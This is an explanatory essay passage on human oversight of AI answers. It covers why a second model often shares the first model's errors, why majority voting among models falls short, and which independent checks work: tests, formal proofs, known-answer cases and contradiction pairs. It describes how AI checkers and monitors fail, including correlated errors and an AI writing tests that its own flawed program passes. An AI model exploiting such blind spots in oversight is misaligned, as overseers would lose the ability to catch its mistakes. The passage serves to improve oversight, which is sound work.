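Searching after reading an AI's answer seems less effective, judging by the freelancers who became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after 20 minutes of research. A person who already has an answer in mind tends to search for it. A search for "90 days notice commercial lease" will return a narrower range of results than a search for "notice period commercial lease".

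An outside source may also be less independent than it looks. A language model learns from text on the internet, so it may have picked up a false claim from the same page a reviewer later uses to check it. The page may itself contain AI-generated text. Five websites that repeat a figure from the same press release count as only one source. The reviewer can trace the figure to the original measurement, but that takes longer than counting the pages that agree.

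### A second AI model

Asking another model is much cheaper than asking another person, but people may be too quick to treat the same answer from two different companies' models as confirmation.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on standard tests and found that pairs often chose the same wrong answer. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although they had no publicly known connection. Models that shared characteristics had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models.

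The finding about accurate models is worrying for anyone who hopes to use one strong model to check another. Part of it may have a less worrying explanation. If a test's answer key contains mistakes, good models will all be marked wrong on those questions for giving the right answer. Accurate models also get the easy questions right, so those they miss may have a particularly tempting wrong option.

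Shared errors also limit how much voting improves accuracy. If 15 independent models were each right 75% of the time, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

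The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because identifying the best model requires knowing the right answers. Without them, an overseer might have picked a model that did worse than the vote. But the voting result is still far below what independent models could achieve.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true. They read these judgments with probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

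The formula at the start of this section explains why. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims, and if the correlation is 0.26, both accept 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model's error rate falls to 15%, both accept only 6.8%. In this example, choosing more accurate models reduces shared errors more than choosing more varied ones.

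These models judged fixed claims separately. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text another has written, as is usual in AI oversight. A fluent explanation could mislead the second model as well as the person.

A second model can still help by narrowing down what a person has to read. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 answers, and a second model objects to half of its mistakes and to 10% of its right answers. The overseer then has 14 answers to investigate, of which five are wrong. But the other 86 still contain five mistakes, an error rate of about 6%, compared with 10% for the full set. If the overseer treats agreement between the models as proof and stops looking at those answers, some of the benefit will be lost.

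Few experiments have tested how people use several models at once. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants received advice from one, three or five AIs. Three advisers raised accuracy from about 71% to 74% in predicting incomes and from about 64% to 68% on a dating task, but made no significant difference in predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Five advisers were no better than three. These averages don't show whether people rejected more wrong advice or just accepted more right advice.

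### What can take the place of a gauge

An engine gauge can expose a false fire warning because its reading depends on the engine, not on the warning light. Reviewers of AI output likewise need evidence that doesn't depend on the AI, and for some tasks they can get it.

A person can find a mistake in an AI-written program by running it, even without understanding the code. For example, an accountant may already know that a particular invoice should come to £107.35. If the AI's invoicing program produces £107.34, there is a mistake, however convincing the AI's explanation of its rounding method.

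A correct result on one invoice shows only that the program handles that invoice. It may still get refunds or foreign currencies wrong, so it matters who chooses the tests. If the AI misunderstood the tax rules and also wrote the tests, the program may pass all of them, just as the questions GPT-4 suggested failed to expose its wrong answers.

A formal proof is a stronger check where one is possible. The AI writes its argument in a precise logical language, and a separate program, called a proof checker, verifies that every step follows from earlier ones. The proof covers all possible inputs instead of a few examples, and a persuasive style doesn't affect the checker's result. The overseer has to trust the checker, but not the AI that wrote the proof.

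The checker cannot determine whether the formal statement expresses what the overseer wanted. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of names, and the AI proves that the program's output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement. To rule this out, the statement must also require that the output contain the same names as the input. A person still has to read the statement carefully, although it is usually much shorter than the proof.

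For many other tasks, an overseer can mix in cases with known answers. A hospital could give an AI old scans for which later tests confirmed the diagnosis, and a law firm could give it contracts that its lawyers have already analysed. The overseer can use these cases to estimate how often the system is wrong, but not to tell whether a particular new answer is wrong.

Such a test also needs many cases. If an AI gets all 100 known cases right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The result also applies only to similar work, so an AI that reads ordinary leases perfectly may fail on an unusual one.

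When the correct answers aren't known, a person can still look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, for example the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that 61 is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and a person can see this without knowing the answer. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake.

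After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes in their written answers. It missed the rest because both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Training a model to answer such pairs consistently would leave fewer contradictions to find, but wouldn't necessarily make it right more often. The method can therefore reveal a problem, but passing it is weak evidence that there is none.

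For some tasks, people have no equivalent of a cockpit gauge to check the AI against when they make the decision. No measurement can establish whether a business idea is original enough to fund, or whether a judge will accept a new legal argument. The outcome may become known later, which helps people learn how far to trust the AI next time, but the record is still incomplete. A company finds out how well the applicants it hired performed, but not how the rejected ones would have done.

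In these cases, an overseer can often check parts of the answer. For a legal argument, they can check that each cited ruling exists and contains the passage the AI quotes. This can catch an invented ruling, but not a bad judgment about whether a court will extend an old ruling to new facts. For that, the overseer has to rely on expert opinion, preferably from people who formed theirs without seeing the AI's answer.
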